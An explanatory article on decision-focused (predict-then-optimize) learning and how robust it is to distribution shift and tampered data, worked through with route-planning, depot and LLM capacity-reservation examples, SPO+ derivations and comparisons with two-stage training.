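# Robustness of decision-focused models to distribution shift and adversarial data

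## What is a decision-focused model, and what can change after it is trained?

Decision-focused learning trains a predictive model whose output feeds an optimization problem. For example, a delivery company predicts travel times and uses them to compute a route, and a fund predicts returns and uses them to compute a portfolio. Usually, the model is trained to predict past data accurately, and optimization software then computes a decision from its predictions. Decision-focused learning instead trains the model to make predictions that lead to good routes or portfolios, even if those predictions are less accurate.

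A decision-focused model that performs well on familiar data may not be robust. It is trained on one set of records for one optimization problem. Once it is in use, the roads, prices or rules may change, and someone may tamper with the data. Whether it then loses more than a model trained for accuracy depends on what changes and how one measures the loss.

### From features to a route

*Smart "Predict, then Optimize"* (Elmachtoub and Grigas, 2017), a founding paper of the field, starts with the example of a vehicle-routing system that runs several times a day. Before a truck leaves, the company knows the current traffic, the weather, the hour, and whether the day is a holiday. A prediction model turns these inputs, called features, into a predicted cost vector ĉ, which contains one travel time for each stretch of road. Optimization software, called a solver, then searches the feasible region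 S for the route with the lowest total predicted travel time. This arrangement is called predict-then-optimize.

The feasible region is the set of decisions that the constraints allow. For a shortest path, a decision is a vector w with a 1 for each stretch of road the truck takes and a 0 for the others. The constraints require the truck to leave every junction it enters, except at the start and the destination. The predicted travel time of a route is ĉ·w. After the trip, the company learns the true travel times c, and the route's actual travel time is c·w. The company records the features and c as a training example, with c as the label.

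Two assumptions simplify this setting. The first is that the constraints are known, so only the costs need predicting. Mandi, Kotary and colleagues (2023) find that almost all the work covered in their survey, *Decision-Focused Learning*, assumes this. The second is that cost is linear in the decision. The best decision then depends on the uncertain costs only through their average given the features, as Liu (2026) points out in a tutorial also titled *Decision-Focused Learning*, so a single predicted vector can contain all the cost information the solver needs. With nonlinear costs or uncertain constraints, a single prediction is generally not enough.

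### Decision regret

Write w(c) for the decision the solver returns when its input is the cost vector c. The decision regret of a prediction ĉ is

regret(ĉ, c) = c·w(ĉ) − c·w(c),

the true cost of the chosen decision minus the true cost of the best one. Suppose a depot has two routes to a customer, and today they take 30 and 35 minutes. Model A predicts 34 and 33. It is off by only four and two minutes, but the solver picks the second route and the truck loses 5 minutes: a regret of 5. Model B predicts 60 and 90, which is absurd as a forecast. The solver picks the first route all the same, and the regret is 0.

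Accurate predictions still limit regret. Liu shows that regret never exceeds the size of the prediction error multiplied by the diameter of the feasible region (the greatest distance between two allowed decisions), so a perfect prediction guarantees a perfect decision. A model with inaccurate predictions can still lead to good decisions, as Model B shows.

Two-stage training fits the model to a statistical loss such as squared error and uses the solver only afterwards. By that standard Model A is far better, with a summed squared error of 20 against 3,925 for Model B. Decision-focused training runs the solver during training and scores each prediction by the decision it leads to, and by that standard Model B is better. A model that predicted the true costs exactly would be best by both standards. The two can favor different models because real models make errors, and training determines where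 those errors fall.

Elmachtoub and Grigas give a small example. Two roads join two points, and each road's travel time is a curved function of a single feature x between 0 and 2, but the model can only fit straight lines. Lines fitted to 20 data points by least squares follow the curves closely but cross in the wrong place, so the solver takes the slower road for a range of x. Lines fitted to minimize regret look nothing like the data, but they cross in the right place and lead to no wrong decisions on the training points. Any pair of lines that crosses between x = 0.8 and x = 0.9, with the correct road faster on each side, does equally well on those points.

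Regret on the training data gives no ground for choosing among these equally good answers, and they may no longer be equally good once conditions change. The case also depends on misspecification, which here means that no straight line matches the true curves. In the paper's simulated shortest-path experiments, the advantage of decision-focused training generally grew with the degree of misspecification.

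### Why regret is hard to train on

Neural networks and many other predictors learn by gradient descent. The training program computes how the loss would respond to a tiny change in each parameter, then adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the loss. This procedure fails when the loss is regret, because a tiny change in a prediction usually leaves regret unchanged. If Model A's prediction for the first route drops from 34 to 33.9, the solver still picks the second route and the regret is still 5. It stays at 5 until the prediction falls below 33, then jumps to 0.

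The same thing happens in any linear program, a problem with linear costs and linear constraints. The solver can always find a best decision at one of the feasible region's finitely many corners. Each corner is optimal for a cone of cost vectors, so a prediction can change within its cone without changing the decision. The gradient of regret is zero inside the cones and undefined on their borders. Doubling every predicted cost doesn't change the decision either, since the doubled vector lies in the same cone.

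There are three usual ways round the problem.

*Differentiating through the solver* means treating the solver as one more layer of the model and computing how its solution responds to the predicted costs. For smooth problems, such as many with a quadratic objective, the derivative follows from the conditions that define an optimum. Linear programs have to be smoothed first. One method adds a quadratic term to the objective so that the solution changes continuously with the predicted costs instead of jumping. Another adds random noise to the predicted costs, solves the problem many times and averages the solutions. Mandi and colleagues classify exact differentiation, smoothing by an added term and smoothing by noise separately, but all three provide a usable derivative, which the solver alone does not.

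Lee, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning via Tangent-Space Projection of Prediction Error*, derived the gradient for a smooth problem whose binding constraints stay the same under small changes. The gradient is P(ĉ − c), which is the ordinary prediction error rescaled by the curvature of the objective and then projected onto the directions in which the decision can still move. Suppose the two-route problem has a quadratic term strong enough for the solution to split the traffic between the routes. The only binding constraint is that the two shares add up to 1. Model A's error is (+4, −2). An equal error on both routes cannot affect the split, so the projection removes the common part, (+1, +1), and leaves (+3, −3), up to a scale factor. Descent then lowers the first prediction and raises the second. Squared error would also correct the common part. The binding constraints determine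 what the projection removes, so other constraints would give a different training signal.

A surrogate loss replaces regret during training and provides useful gradients. The best-known one, SPO+, has its own section below.

*Decision-Focused Learning without Differentiable Optimization* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that learns a surrogate loss. For each training example, the method samples predictions near the true label, runs the solver on each to measure the loss from the resulting decision, and fits a simple convex function to the results. One version of this function is a squared error with a separate weight for each coordinate; another also weights overestimates and underestimates differently. The predictor then trains on the fitted functions without running the solver. In tests on three resource-allocation problems, the learned losses beat two-stage training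 on all three and hand-made surrogates on two. The method assumes that predictions will be close to the true labels, because the fitted functions approximate the decision loss only there.

### SPO+, worked through

Elmachtoub and Grigas built SPO+ as an upper bound on regret. For any number α, one can split the true cost of the chosen decision into two parts:

c·w(ĉ) = (c − αĉ)·w(ĉ) + αĉ·w(ĉ).

The first part cannot exceed the largest value of (c − αĉ)·w over the whole feasible region. In the second part, ĉ·w(ĉ) cannot exceed ĉ·w(c), because w(ĉ) is the cheapest decision under the predicted costs. Setting α = 2, putting in these two upper limits and subtracting the best true cost gives

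SPO+(ĉ, c) = max over w in S of (c − 2ĉ)·w + 2ĉ·w(c) − c·w(c).

This function is convex in ĉ, so descent over predictions cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is not global. One subgradient (a slope that is also defined at the function's kinks) is 2(w(c) − w(2ĉ − c)). The solver can compute w(c) once for each training example, so each training step needs one more call, on the cost vector 2ĉ − c.

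For the two routes, with true times of 30 and 35, the SPO+ formula simplifies to 5 minus twice the predicted gap (second route minus first), or 0 if that is negative. Model A predicts a gap of −1, so its SPO+ loss is 7, compared with a regret of 5. The slope is (2, −2), so descent again lowers the first prediction and raises the second. If the predictions move to 33 and 33.5, the decision is correct and the regret is 0, but the loss is still 4, and training continues until the predicted gap reaches 2.5 minutes, half the true gap. SPO+ therefore builds in a margin, and Elmachtoub and Grigas prove that in the special case of two-way classification it is exactly the hinge loss used by the support vector machine, a standard classifier. Model B, which predicts 60 and 90, has an SPO+ loss of 0 because SPO+, like regret, does not penalize a forecast for being far too high or too low overall if the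 predicted gap is wide enough.

Minimizing a surrogate should also minimize regret. *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"* proves that this holds for SPO+ when the cost distribution has positive density everywhere and is symmetric about its mean, the mean cost vector has a single best decision, and there is more than one decision to choose from. Under these conditions, the prediction that minimizes SPO+ is the mean cost vector, which also minimizes expected regret. Least squares leads to the same vector. The result can fail without symmetry. In one of the paper's counterexamples, the cost distribution is asymmetric and the SPO+ minimizer is the zero vector, under which every decision ties, although the mean costs single out one decision as best. Heyuan Liu and Paul Grigas (2021), in *Risk Bounds and Calibration for a Smart Predict-then-Optimize Method*, extended the result to finite training sets,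 showing that a model that minimizes SPO+ on the sample has, with high probability, close to the lowest possible regret. These guarantees cover new data only if it comes from the training distribution.

### What can change

The kinds of change differ in which part of the pipeline they touch, and in whether anyone intends harm.

| Kind of change | What differs | Example from route planning |
|---|---|---|
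| Covariate shift | The features follow a new distribution, but the same features still imply the same costs | A wet autumn brings far more rainy mornings than the training year had |
| Cost shift | The same features now imply other costs | New traffic lights slow one road in all weathers |
| Constraint shift | The feasible region | A bridge closes, and every route across it drops out |
| Changed objective | What counts as cost | The company starts to minimize fuel instead of minutes |
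| Label noise | Recorded training costs stray from the true ones by accident | The log counts a driver's lunch stop as travel time |
| Poisoning attack | Someone plants or alters training records | A competitor uploads fake slow trips on the best road |
| Adversarial label drift | True costs move, after training, in the direction that hurts the decision most | A toll operator raises the charge on whichever road the trucks favour |
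| Evasion attack | Someone makes a small change to the inputs of the finished model | A hacked sensor reports slightly slower traffic, just enough to tip the choice |

Label noise and poisoning occur before training ends, though the company may notice the harm only in use. The others come afterwards.

In practice, a change rarely fits only one of these categories. Wen, Fan and Yang (2026), in *3D-Learning*, consider an operator of language-model services who must reserve computing capacity ahead of demand. Reserving too little degrades the service, and reserving too much wastes money. User demand, the mix of tasks and market conditions all change over time. These changes alter the features the predictor sees and, quite possibly, the workload that a given set of features implies, which would be covariate shift and cost shift at once. Wen and colleagues argue that decision-focused models are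 vulnerable here because their training minimizes decision cost on the training distribution alone. But a two-stage model also trains on that distribution alone, so the argument does not yet show which of the two suffers more.

In adversarial label drift, unlike an ordinary cost shift, an adversary picks the costs in response to the decision. When labels are fixed, the second term of regret, the best achievable cost c·w(c), doesn't depend on the model's prediction, so training can leave it out. Mo Liu notes in the tutorial that training can't leave it out under adversarial drift, because the best achievable cost then changes with the decision.

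A shift can also make a decision infeasible if the uncertain quantity is in a constraint. *Prescriptive Learning of Linear Policies with Feasibility Guarantees for Binary Decision-Making* (2026) gives a minimal example with a yes-or-no decision. "Yes" is the better answer whenever it is allowed, and it is allowed only when an uncertain parameter is at most 1. The test samples are shifted upward, and the last four lie above 1, so a policy that has learned to always answer "yes" violates the constraint on those four. Regret doesn't measure this failure because it compares the objective values of feasible decisions.

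### Three measures of robustness

When the decisions remain feasible, "less robust" can mean at least three things: higher regret after the change, a larger absolute increase in regret, or a higher ratio of regret after the change to regret before it. These measures can rank two models in opposite orders.

Suppose that an accuracy-trained model's average regret rises from 10 minutes a day before the change to 14 after it, while a decision-focused model's rises from 4 to 10. The decision-focused model has degraded more in both absolute terms (6 minutes against 4) and relative terms (a factor of 2.5 against 1.4). But its regret after the change is still 4 minutes a day lower, so a company choosing between the two should take it unless it expects harsher changes than this one. If the decision-focused model's regret had risen only to 7, the two measures of degradation would have disagreed, because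 its regret would have risen by fewer minutes (3 against 4) but by a larger factor (1.75 against 1.4).

The ratio is especially easy to misread for decision-focused models because their starting regret is often small. If regret rises from 0.1 minutes to 0.5, it has grown fivefold, but the truck arrives only 24 seconds later. If the starting regret is zero, as it is on the training points in Elmachtoub and Grigas's two-road example, the ratio is undefined.

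After a change, one also has to measure regret against the best decision still available. If the 30-minute route closes, every model sends the truck down the 35-minute route. The trip takes 5 minutes longer than the best trip before the closure, but the regret is zero because no model could have done better. An experiment that reports only total travel time would count those 5 minutes against the predictor.

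## Why could decision-focused training make a predictor more fragile, or less?

The main reason to expect decision-focused models to be more fragile, as the two-road example suggested, is that training on regret can't choose among predictors that lead to the same decisions on the training data, and these predictors may lead to different decisions after a shift. The main reason to expect them to be less fragile is that an accuracy-trained model that can't fit the true costs exactly makes errors everywhere, including at the points where the best decision changes.

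### What regret leaves undetermined

In a road network, predictions can change in more ways than scale without changing regret. Suppose a model adds three minutes to its prediction for every road into a junction and subtracts three minutes from every road out of it. A route through the junction uses one road in and one road out, so its predicted total stays the same. At the depot or the destination, the adjustment changes every route's total by the same amount, so the ranking of routes stays the same. On a five-by-five grid of junctions joined by 40 one-way roads, adjustments of this kind account for 24 of the 40 dimensions of the cost vector, and only the other 16 affect the choice of route.

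In smooth problems too, the errors that Lee and colleagues' projection filters out can grow to any size without changing the training signal, as long as the same constraints stay binding.

Decision-focused training also leaves the order of the routes below the best one largely unconstrained. Suppose three routes take 30, 35 and 60 minutes, and a model predicts 10, 50 and 20. Its regret is zero because the first route still has the shortest predicted time. If the first route closes, the solver sends the truck down the third, and the regret is 25 minutes.

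How much harm this freedom does depends on what changes. The junction adjustments remain harmless when a road closes, because every remaining route through a junction still uses one road in and one road out. A uniform rescaling is also harmless then. Both become dangerous when someone compares the predictions with a time in real minutes, such as a delivery deadline. If the model ranks the slower routes in the wrong order, this matters as soon as the fastest route closes.

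Looking at a single training example exaggerates the problem, because one set of parameters produces the predictions for all training days, and different routes are fastest on different days. A model with low regret on all of them must place many boundaries between routes correctly, which narrows the range of suitable parameters. Which parameters training selects from that range depends on its starting point, the surrogate loss and any penalty on large parameters, all of which may be unrelated to how conditions will change.

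### The guarantee that comes with accuracy

The limit that accuracy places on regret holds for every feasible region at once. To see why, split the regret in two:

regret(ĉ, c) = c·(w(ĉ) − w(c)) = (c − ĉ)·(w(ĉ) − w(c)) + ĉ·(w(ĉ) − w(c)).

The last term is never positive, because w(ĉ) is the cheapest decision under the predicted costs. Drop it, and use the fact that the product of two vectors never exceeds the product of their lengths (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality):

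regret(ĉ, c) ≤ ‖ĉ − c‖ · ‖w(ĉ) − w(c)‖ ≤ ‖ĉ − c‖ · diam(S).

This proof, from Mo Liu's tutorial, uses only one fact about S, that the solver finds the optimal decision in it. If the company closes a road or replaces S altogether, the same prediction error still limits the regret, with the new region's diameter replacing the old one.

In the earlier two-route example, the true times were 30 and 35 minutes. Model A predicted 34 and 33. Its error vector has a length of about 4.5, and the two decisions are √2 apart, so its regret can't exceed about 6.3 (it was 5). Model B predicted 60 and 90. The same calculation limits its regret to about 89, although it was 0. If a toll road opens that always takes 50 minutes, and the company knows this, the errors and the maximum distance between decisions stay the same, so the limits do too. With Model A, the solver still picks the 35-minute route, for a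 regret of 5. With Model B, it now picks the toll road, for a regret of 20.

Low regret on one region gives no such limit for another. It shows only that the prediction lies in the cone of a good decision, and another region divides the same space of cost vectors into different cones. Multiplying Model B's predictions by ten leaves its regret on the original two routes at zero. But if the region also included a 500-minute detour, the solver would choose it over either route, for a regret of 470. Larger multipliers allow arbitrarily large regret.

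Randomness in the costs doesn't weaken the guarantee, even though it gives a perfect forecast of their mean some squared error. Liu splits expected regret into the regret of using the mean cost vector, which no prediction can avoid, and the regret of ĉ measured against that mean. The bound applies to the second part, where the error is the distance from ĉ to the mean.

A low average error on the training data is weak evidence of low error on days unlike those in training, so the guarantee is more useful when the constraints change than when the data change.

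### One line, many equally good answers

Suppose that each day a company chooses between a risky option that costs x² and a safe one that costs 1. The company sees x before choosing, and during training x is uniform between 0 and 3. It knows the safe option's cost and predicts the risky option's cost with a straight line. The best rule is to take the risky option whenever x is below 1.

For least squares, the slope is the covariance of x and x² divided by the variance of x, or 2.25/0.75 = 3. The line must also pass through the point of averages (1.5, 3), which makes it 3x − 1.5. It reaches the safe cost of 1 at x = 0.833 instead of at 1. Between these two values the company pays 1 when it could have paid x², so the mean regret is

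(1/3) ∫ (1 − x²) dx, taken from 0.833 to 1, which is about 0.009.

Any rising line through (1, 1) switches in the right place and has zero regret, so the slope makes no difference in training. But the slope matters a lot if the safe option later costs 4, because it then determines how close the model's switching point is to the right one, x = 2.

| Predicted risky cost | Mean squared error in training | Mean regret in training | Mean regret if x is uniform on [0, 1] | Mean regret if the safe option costs 4 |
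|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3x − 1.5 (least squares) | 0.45 | 0.009 | 0.026 | 0.018 |
| x | 5.70 | 0 | 0 | 0.78 |
| 3x − 2 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10x − 9 | 46.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.29 |

When x moves to the interval from 0 to 1, the regret of least squares triples, because all its mistakes occur when x is between 0.833 and 1, and such days are now three times as common. The lines through (1, 1) still make no mistakes. Decision-focused training is therefore more robust here, both in its regret after the shift and in how much its regret changes.

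When the safe option's price rises to 4, the company always takes the risky option if it uses the line ĉ = x, which never predicts a cost above 3 on this range. For x between 2 and 3 it pays x² instead of 4, and its mean regret is 0.78. Least squares switches to the safe option at x = 1.83, close to the correct point of 2, and has a mean regret of 0.018. But the line 3x − 2, which training on regret can't distinguish from ĉ = x, switches at exactly 2 and has no regret. A decision-focused model may therefore do far worse than least squares after this change, or better. The margin in SPO+ would exclude ĉ = x, since the SPO+ loss in this example is zero only for lines through (1, 1) with a slope of at least 2, but it would still allow 10x − 9.

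Accuracy helps whatever the safe option costs, since the mean regret of least squares never exceeds about 0.065. The bound guarantees only that it is at most 0.67, the square root of the mean squared error (the factor √2 drops out because the company predicts just one of the two costs). The regret of ĉ = x reaches 1.15, at a safe price of 3, and even that of 3x − 2 reaches 0.12, at a price of 7. Training data with varied prices would also have ruled out ĉ = x. If the safe option had cost 1 on some training days and 4 on others, only the line through (1, 1) and (2, 4), which is 3x − 2, would have had zero regret.

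A cost shift can favor either model. Suppose the cost of the risky option rises 44 percent, to 1.44x². The right switching point drops to 0.833, where least squares already switches, so the regret of least squares falls to zero, while every line through (1, 1) now has a regret of 0.012. If the cost instead falls 36 percent, the right switching point rises to 1.25, and least squares has a regret of 0.041, against 0.016 for the decision-focused lines. A decision-focused model is exact for the costs it was trained on, but that does not protect it when the costs change. The least-squares error happened to help in the first case and hurt in the second.

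Least squares is also sensitive, because its line depends on all the data, including days on which the choice is obvious. Suppose the training period had covered x from 0 to 6. Nobody should take the risky option on any of the extra days, but including them would have changed the fitted line to 6x − 6 and moved the switching point from 0.833 to 1.167. The decision-focused lines would still have switched at 1. So when a line can't match the curve, a two-stage model's decisions depend on how common different conditions were in training, even conditions in which the choice is obvious.

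### When new weather favors the accurate model

The decision-focused lines still led to the right choices after the change in x because they had done so at every value of x in training. A misspecified model often can't do this. It must then make some wrong decisions, and training on regret puts them where they add least to the total regret on the training data.

Suppose a trucking company can use a highway or a back road. The back road takes 1 minute longer than the highway on dry days, 1 minute less in rain and 4 minutes longer in snow. The company codes dry, rainy and snowy days as 0, 1 and 2 and fits a straight line to the back road's extra travel time. In training, 45 percent of days are dry, 45 percent rainy and 10 percent snowy. No line can be positive at 0, negative at 1 and positive at 2, so any line gets the sign wrong for at least one kind of weather.

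The lowest possible mean regret is 0.4 minutes. A falling line achieves it, choosing correctly on dry and rainy days but sending trucks down the back road in snow. Least squares fits a line that is always positive, so the trucks always take the highway and lose a minute on rainy days, for a mean regret of 0.45 minutes. In a winter when each kind of weather is equally common, the decision-focused model's mean regret rises to 1.33 minutes, while that of least squares falls to 0.33.

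For both kinds of model, mean regret can grow at most k-fold if no feature value becomes more than k times as common as it was in training, because regret is never negative. Least squares reached this limit in the x² example (k = 3), and the decision-focused model reached it in the snow example (k = 3.33). A small regret in training therefore protects against moderate covariate shifts, but not against feature values that never occurred in training. In the x² example, all the lines in the table lead to the risky option for every negative x, so if x moved to the interval from −2 to −1, the average loss would be 1.33 for each line.

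### When the model class contains the truth

Decision-focused training had the advantage in these examples because the model class was misspecified, meaning that no model in it matched the true relation between features and costs. Several papers have analyzed the well-specified case, and their results favor the two-stage approach.

*Fast Rates for Contextual Linear Optimization* (Hu, Kallus and Mao, 2020) compares least squares with direct minimization of the decision cost on the training data, for linear costs over a feasible region with finitely many corners. It assumes that the n training examples are independent, that new cases come from the same distribution, and that the model class has limited complexity and contains the true mean-cost function. Under these assumptions alone, its bounds on expected regret shrink at about the same rate for both methods, in proportion to 1/√n, ignoring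 logarithmic factors.

The difference appears when near-ties between decisions are rare. Let Δ(x) be the gap in mean cost between the best corner and the best non-optimal corner. Hu and colleagues assume that the probability of a gap between 0 and δ is at most proportional to δ^α, so a larger α means fewer near-ties. In the x² example α is 1, because the gap is smaller than δ only on a stretch of x about δ wide. Under some further technical conditions, the regret bound for least squares shrinks as n^(−(1+α)/2), and the bound for direct training on decisions shrinks as n^(−(1+α)/(2+α)). For α = 1 these are 1/n and 1/n^(2/3), or 0.001 and 0.01 with 1,000 examples, ignoring constants. Hu and colleagues also prove that no method can guarantee a better rate than the slower one if it assumes only that the right decision rule is among its candidates, so a tighter analysis would not improve that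 rate without further assumptions.

Their simplest example shows where the slower rate comes from. The decision is a number between −1 and 1, the feature x is uniform on the same interval, and the cost coefficient is x plus noise with variance σ². The candidate predictors are the functions x − θ, and the true θ is 0. A wrong θ gives a mean regret of θ²/2. Least squares estimates θ from the average difference between features and costs, so every example helps determine it, and its mean regret is σ²/(2n). Under direct training on decisions, every θ between two neighboring observed values of x leads to the same decisions on the sample, so the data can't distinguish them. In 500 simulations at each sample size from 32 to 2,048, regret fell roughly as n^(−1.02) for least squares and n^(−0.67) for direct training. Leaving θ undetermined between neighboring values therefore slows learning even when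 the distribution doesn't change after training.

Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation*, reached a similar result for smooth, nonlinear costs, where the model has to describe a whole probability distribution of outcomes instead of a mean. The two-stage method fits its parameters by maximum likelihood, which picks the parameters that make the observed data most probable. The integrated method, their version of decision-focused training, picks the parameters whose decisions have the lowest cost on the sample. When the model class is well specified, both methods' regret tends to zero in proportion to 1/n, but the two-stage method's limiting regret (scaled up by n) is no more likely than the integrated method's to exceed any given threshold.

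The proof rests on a second-order approximation. Near the true parameter θ₀, the regret of an estimate θ is about

½ (θ − θ₀)ᵀ H (θ − θ₀),

where H measures how sharply the expected cost curves around the optimum. H is the same for both methods, so only the spread of the estimates matters. By a classical theorem, the Cramér–Rao bound, maximum likelihood has the smallest spread in large samples. The result holds only in the limit of much data, though the experiments in the paper showed similar trends in smaller samples.

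### When the class does not contain the truth

The order reverses when the model is misspecified. More data then reduce the estimation noise but can't remove the model's bias. Elmachtoub and colleagues show that each method's regret settles at a constant, and that the integrated method's constant is never higher. This is because, with enough data, the integrated method finds the parameters with the lowest expected cost in the model class, while maximum likelihood finds the best-fitting distribution, which may lead to a worse decision. In the x² example, the constants are 0.009 for least squares and 0 for decision-focused training.

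Hu and colleagues found that either least squares or decision-focused training could have lower regret, depending on the model. They simulated a shortest-path problem on a five-by-five grid with 40 roads, where the true costs were degree-five polynomials of five features. They used SPO+ for the decision-focused training because minimizing regret directly was too hard to compute. With a correctly specified model, least squares had lower regret. With a linear model in the raw features, SPO+ did better, although its regret was still high in absolute terms. With a flexible kernel model, least squares again did better, and its regret was close to that of the correctly specified case. So an analyst who can use a flexible model may not need decision-focused training, while one who needs a simple model, perhaps to explain it to others, has more to gain from it. The kernel comparison is the least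 clean because SPO+ required so much computation that the researchers trained it by an approximate method on samples above 500.

Real models are rarely exactly right, so the degree of misspecification matters more than its presence. Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization*, find that decision-focused training improves the two largest terms in the regret when the model is misspecified, while two-stage training can do better when the model is nearly right. *The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Data-Driven Optimization* (2025) finds that decision-focused training has lower bias and lower regret than two-stage training when misspecification is severe relative to the noise in the data. With the same slightly wrong model, two-stage training can therefore do better on a small sample, where noise dominates, and decision-focused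 training can do better on a large one.

### What the theory implies after a change

All these results assume that new data come from the training distribution. Working out what they imply under changed conditions takes a further step of reasoning, which differs between the two cases.

If the model class is well specified, least squares approaches the true mean costs. Decisions based on its predictions are then nearly right for any mix of the feature values that occurred in training and, by the accuracy bound, for any known feasible region. Only a cost shift, or features unlike any in training, can make those decisions much worse. This supports Hu and colleagues' claim that two-stage models have a practical advantage because a manager can use their predictions to explore what would happen under other constraints.

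Decision-focused training has the same protection only if no other model achieves regret as low as the true model's. Elmachtoub and colleagues assume this, since their conditions require a single best parameter and exclude models with more parameters than decision variables. With linear costs, the condition fails for any class that contains rescaled copies of its members, such as the class of all linear functions. The true function and ten times the true function then lead to identical decisions in training, but only the true function gives the right answer when a toll road with a known travel time opens.

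In a misspecified class, the ranking of the two methods may change if the data distribution or the feasible region changes, because a different member of the class may then be best. In the weather example, the decision-focused model was the best line for the training year but the worse of the two in the snowy winter. We therefore can't predict from the theory whether decision-focused models will keep their advantage. The theory does suggest that the advantage is safest when the model makes few wrong decisions in training, and makes them in conditions that won't become much more common.

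### Accurate predictions of the wrong quantity

The accuracy bound concerns errors in the cost vector itself. Many companies instead predict the quantities that make up each cost separately, then combine them. For example, a firm choosing a depot site may multiply predicted orders by predicted travel time. *The Perils of Learning Before Optimizing* (Cameron, Hartford and colleagues, 2022) shows that two-stage training can fail badly in this setting, even with unlimited data and a model that predicts the mean of each quantity perfectly.

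When two quantities are correlated, the mean of their product differs from the product of their means. Suppose half of all days are dry, with 10 orders and 20 minutes of driving per delivery from a depot in the city center. The other half are rainy, with 30 orders and 40 minutes per delivery. The means are 20 orders and 30 minutes, and their product is 600 minutes of driving a day. The true average is 700, because the slow days are also the busy ones. A depot by the freeway that takes 33 minutes per delivery in any weather would average 660. A two-stage model that predicts the means perfectly would still choose the city center, which adds an average of 40 minutes of driving a day compared with the freeway depot.

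Cameron and colleagues construct problems in which the ratio of the two-stage cost to the decision-focused cost grows without limit as the number of decision variables increases. They also prove that two-stage training is optimal if each cost coefficient is a linear function of the predicted quantities, or a product of two quantities that are independent given the features. In the depot example, either adding the weather to the features or predicting the product directly would solve the problem. Predicting the product makes the task ordinary cost prediction again, so the accuracy bound applies.

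Their simulation placed one depot among 20 possible sites to serve 20 customers and varied the correlation between demand and travel time from −1 to 1. Decision-focused training matched the best achievable result at every correlation. The two-stage method fell further behind as the correlation rose above zero, because it underestimated the cost of half the sites and tended to choose one of them. At negative correlations it overestimated the cost of the same sites but usually still picked the right one, so its errors did harm only when they changed the decision. The researchers found no public data from a real application to repeat the test on, but they did find published work on bus lines, ride-sharing and supply chains that multiplies demand by travel time or cost without accounting for shared causes such as weather or season.

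The correlation that decision-focused training takes into account may change. Suppose the depot company reschedules its deliveries so that days with many orders no longer coincide with days of slow travel, while the average number of orders and the average travel time stay the same. The city-center depot now needs 600 minutes a day, so the two-stage model, which was wrong before, is now right. A decision-focused model that learned the old figure of 700 still chooses the freeway site and loses 60 minutes a day.

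## What happens when the data shift, and does training for the worst case help?

Wen and colleagues tested decision-focused models on real shifts in demand for language-model services. They trained the models on 751 sequences of requests made in 2023 to a conversation service on Microsoft's Azure cloud. For each of 28 time slots, a neural network predicts the workload in tokens (the units of text a language model processes), and the operator reserves computing capacity accordingly. Idle capacity draws about a third as much power as active capacity.

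The test data were other conversations from 2023, conversations from 2024, requests to a code-writing service from both years, and mixtures of these. Regret in the table is the percentage of the best possible net benefit that the operator misses.

| Test data | Distance from training data | Plain decision-focused | With masked copies | KL-robust | Wasserstein-robust | 3D-Learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
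| Conversations 2023 | 0.0001 | 13.0 | 9.7 | 8.0 | 6.8 | 5.2 |
| Conversations 2024 | 0.096 | 10.0 | 7.1 | 6.0 | 8.3 | 2.8 |
| Code 2023 | 0.146 | 39.9 | 32.4 | 29.7 | 30.9 | 22.1 |
| Code 2024 | 0.101 | 61.0 | 46.5 | 45.6 | 62.7 | 27.8 |
| Code 2023 and code 2024 | 0.157 | 68.3 | 52.2 | 50.7 | 68.9 | 31.4 |
| Code 2023 and conversations 2024 | 0.136 | 17.9 | 13.2 | 12.1 | 16.8 | 7.0 |
| Code 2024 and conversations 2024 | 0.069 | 43.6 | 32.6 | 30.7 | 39.8 | 18.1 |

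The last three columns show forms of worst-case training, explained below. "Masked copies" means plain decision-focused training on the original data plus copies with about 5 percent of the entries replaced by zeros.

The plain decision-focused model lost 13 percent of the net benefit on familiar data and 68 percent on the hardest shift. But it did slightly better on the 2024 conversations than on the 2023 ones. The 2024 conversations and the 2024 code requests are about equally far from the training data, yet the model's regret was six times as high on the code. *What is the Right Notion of Distance between Predict-then-Optimize Tasks?* (2024) argues for a similar reason that a distance between datasets should take the decisions into account.

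### Would an accuracy-trained model have dropped less?

We can't answer this question from the experiment, because it didn't include an ordinary two-stage model. The closest was a version of 3D-Learning trained on squared error. The decision-focused version did 6.1 percent better on average, but slightly worse on three of the seven test sets, including the unshifted one. 3D-Learning has less than half the average regret of the plain decision-focused model, so its squared-error version must also have much lower regret than that model. The choice of training data therefore mattered much more here than the choice of loss.

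The answer also depends on how robustness is measured. From the unshifted data to the hardest shift, regret rose by 55 percentage points for the plain model and 26 for 3D-Learning, but it grew 5.3-fold for the plain model and 6.1-fold for 3D-Learning. By the ratio, the plain model is the most robust in the table, although an operator would prefer 3D-Learning on every test set.

In theory, neither kind of training has a general advantage when costs shift. For a fixed decision w and cost vector c, regret is the largest value of c·(w − v) over all feasible decisions v. If the cost vector moves by a distance δ, none of these values changes by more than δ times the diameter of the feasible region, so regret can rise by at most that amount, regardless of how the model was trained. Under covariate shift, the earlier k-fold limit applies to both kinds of model, so the one that starts with less regret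 has the lower maximum, though either model's regret may stay well below its maximum.

### Training against a set of distributions

Distributionally robust training prepares the predictor for many distributions at once. It solves

min over θ, max over P in B(P₀, ε), of E_P[f(w(ĉ), c)],

where θ stands for the predictor's parameters, f for the cost of the decision, and P₀ for the training distribution. The ambiguity set B(P₀, ε) contains every distribution within a distance ε of P₀, and ε is its radius. Training alternates between two steps. The first holds the predictor fixed and searches the set for the distribution on which its decisions cost most. The second adjusts the predictor to lower the cost on that distribution.

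In the earlier weather example, the line with the lowest mean regret in training lost 4 minutes on each snowy day (10 percent of days). The least-squares line always gave the highway as the route, which lost a minute on each rainy day (45 percent of days).

Suppose the ambiguity set contains every mix of weather P whose Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the training mix, the sum of P·ln(P/P₀) over the kinds of weather, is at most 0.012. Snow can then make up at most 15 percent of days, and rain at most 53 percent. The worst mean regret is 0.60 minutes for the first line and 0.53 for the highway line, so robust training prefers the highway line. (A line that errs only on dry days ties with it.)

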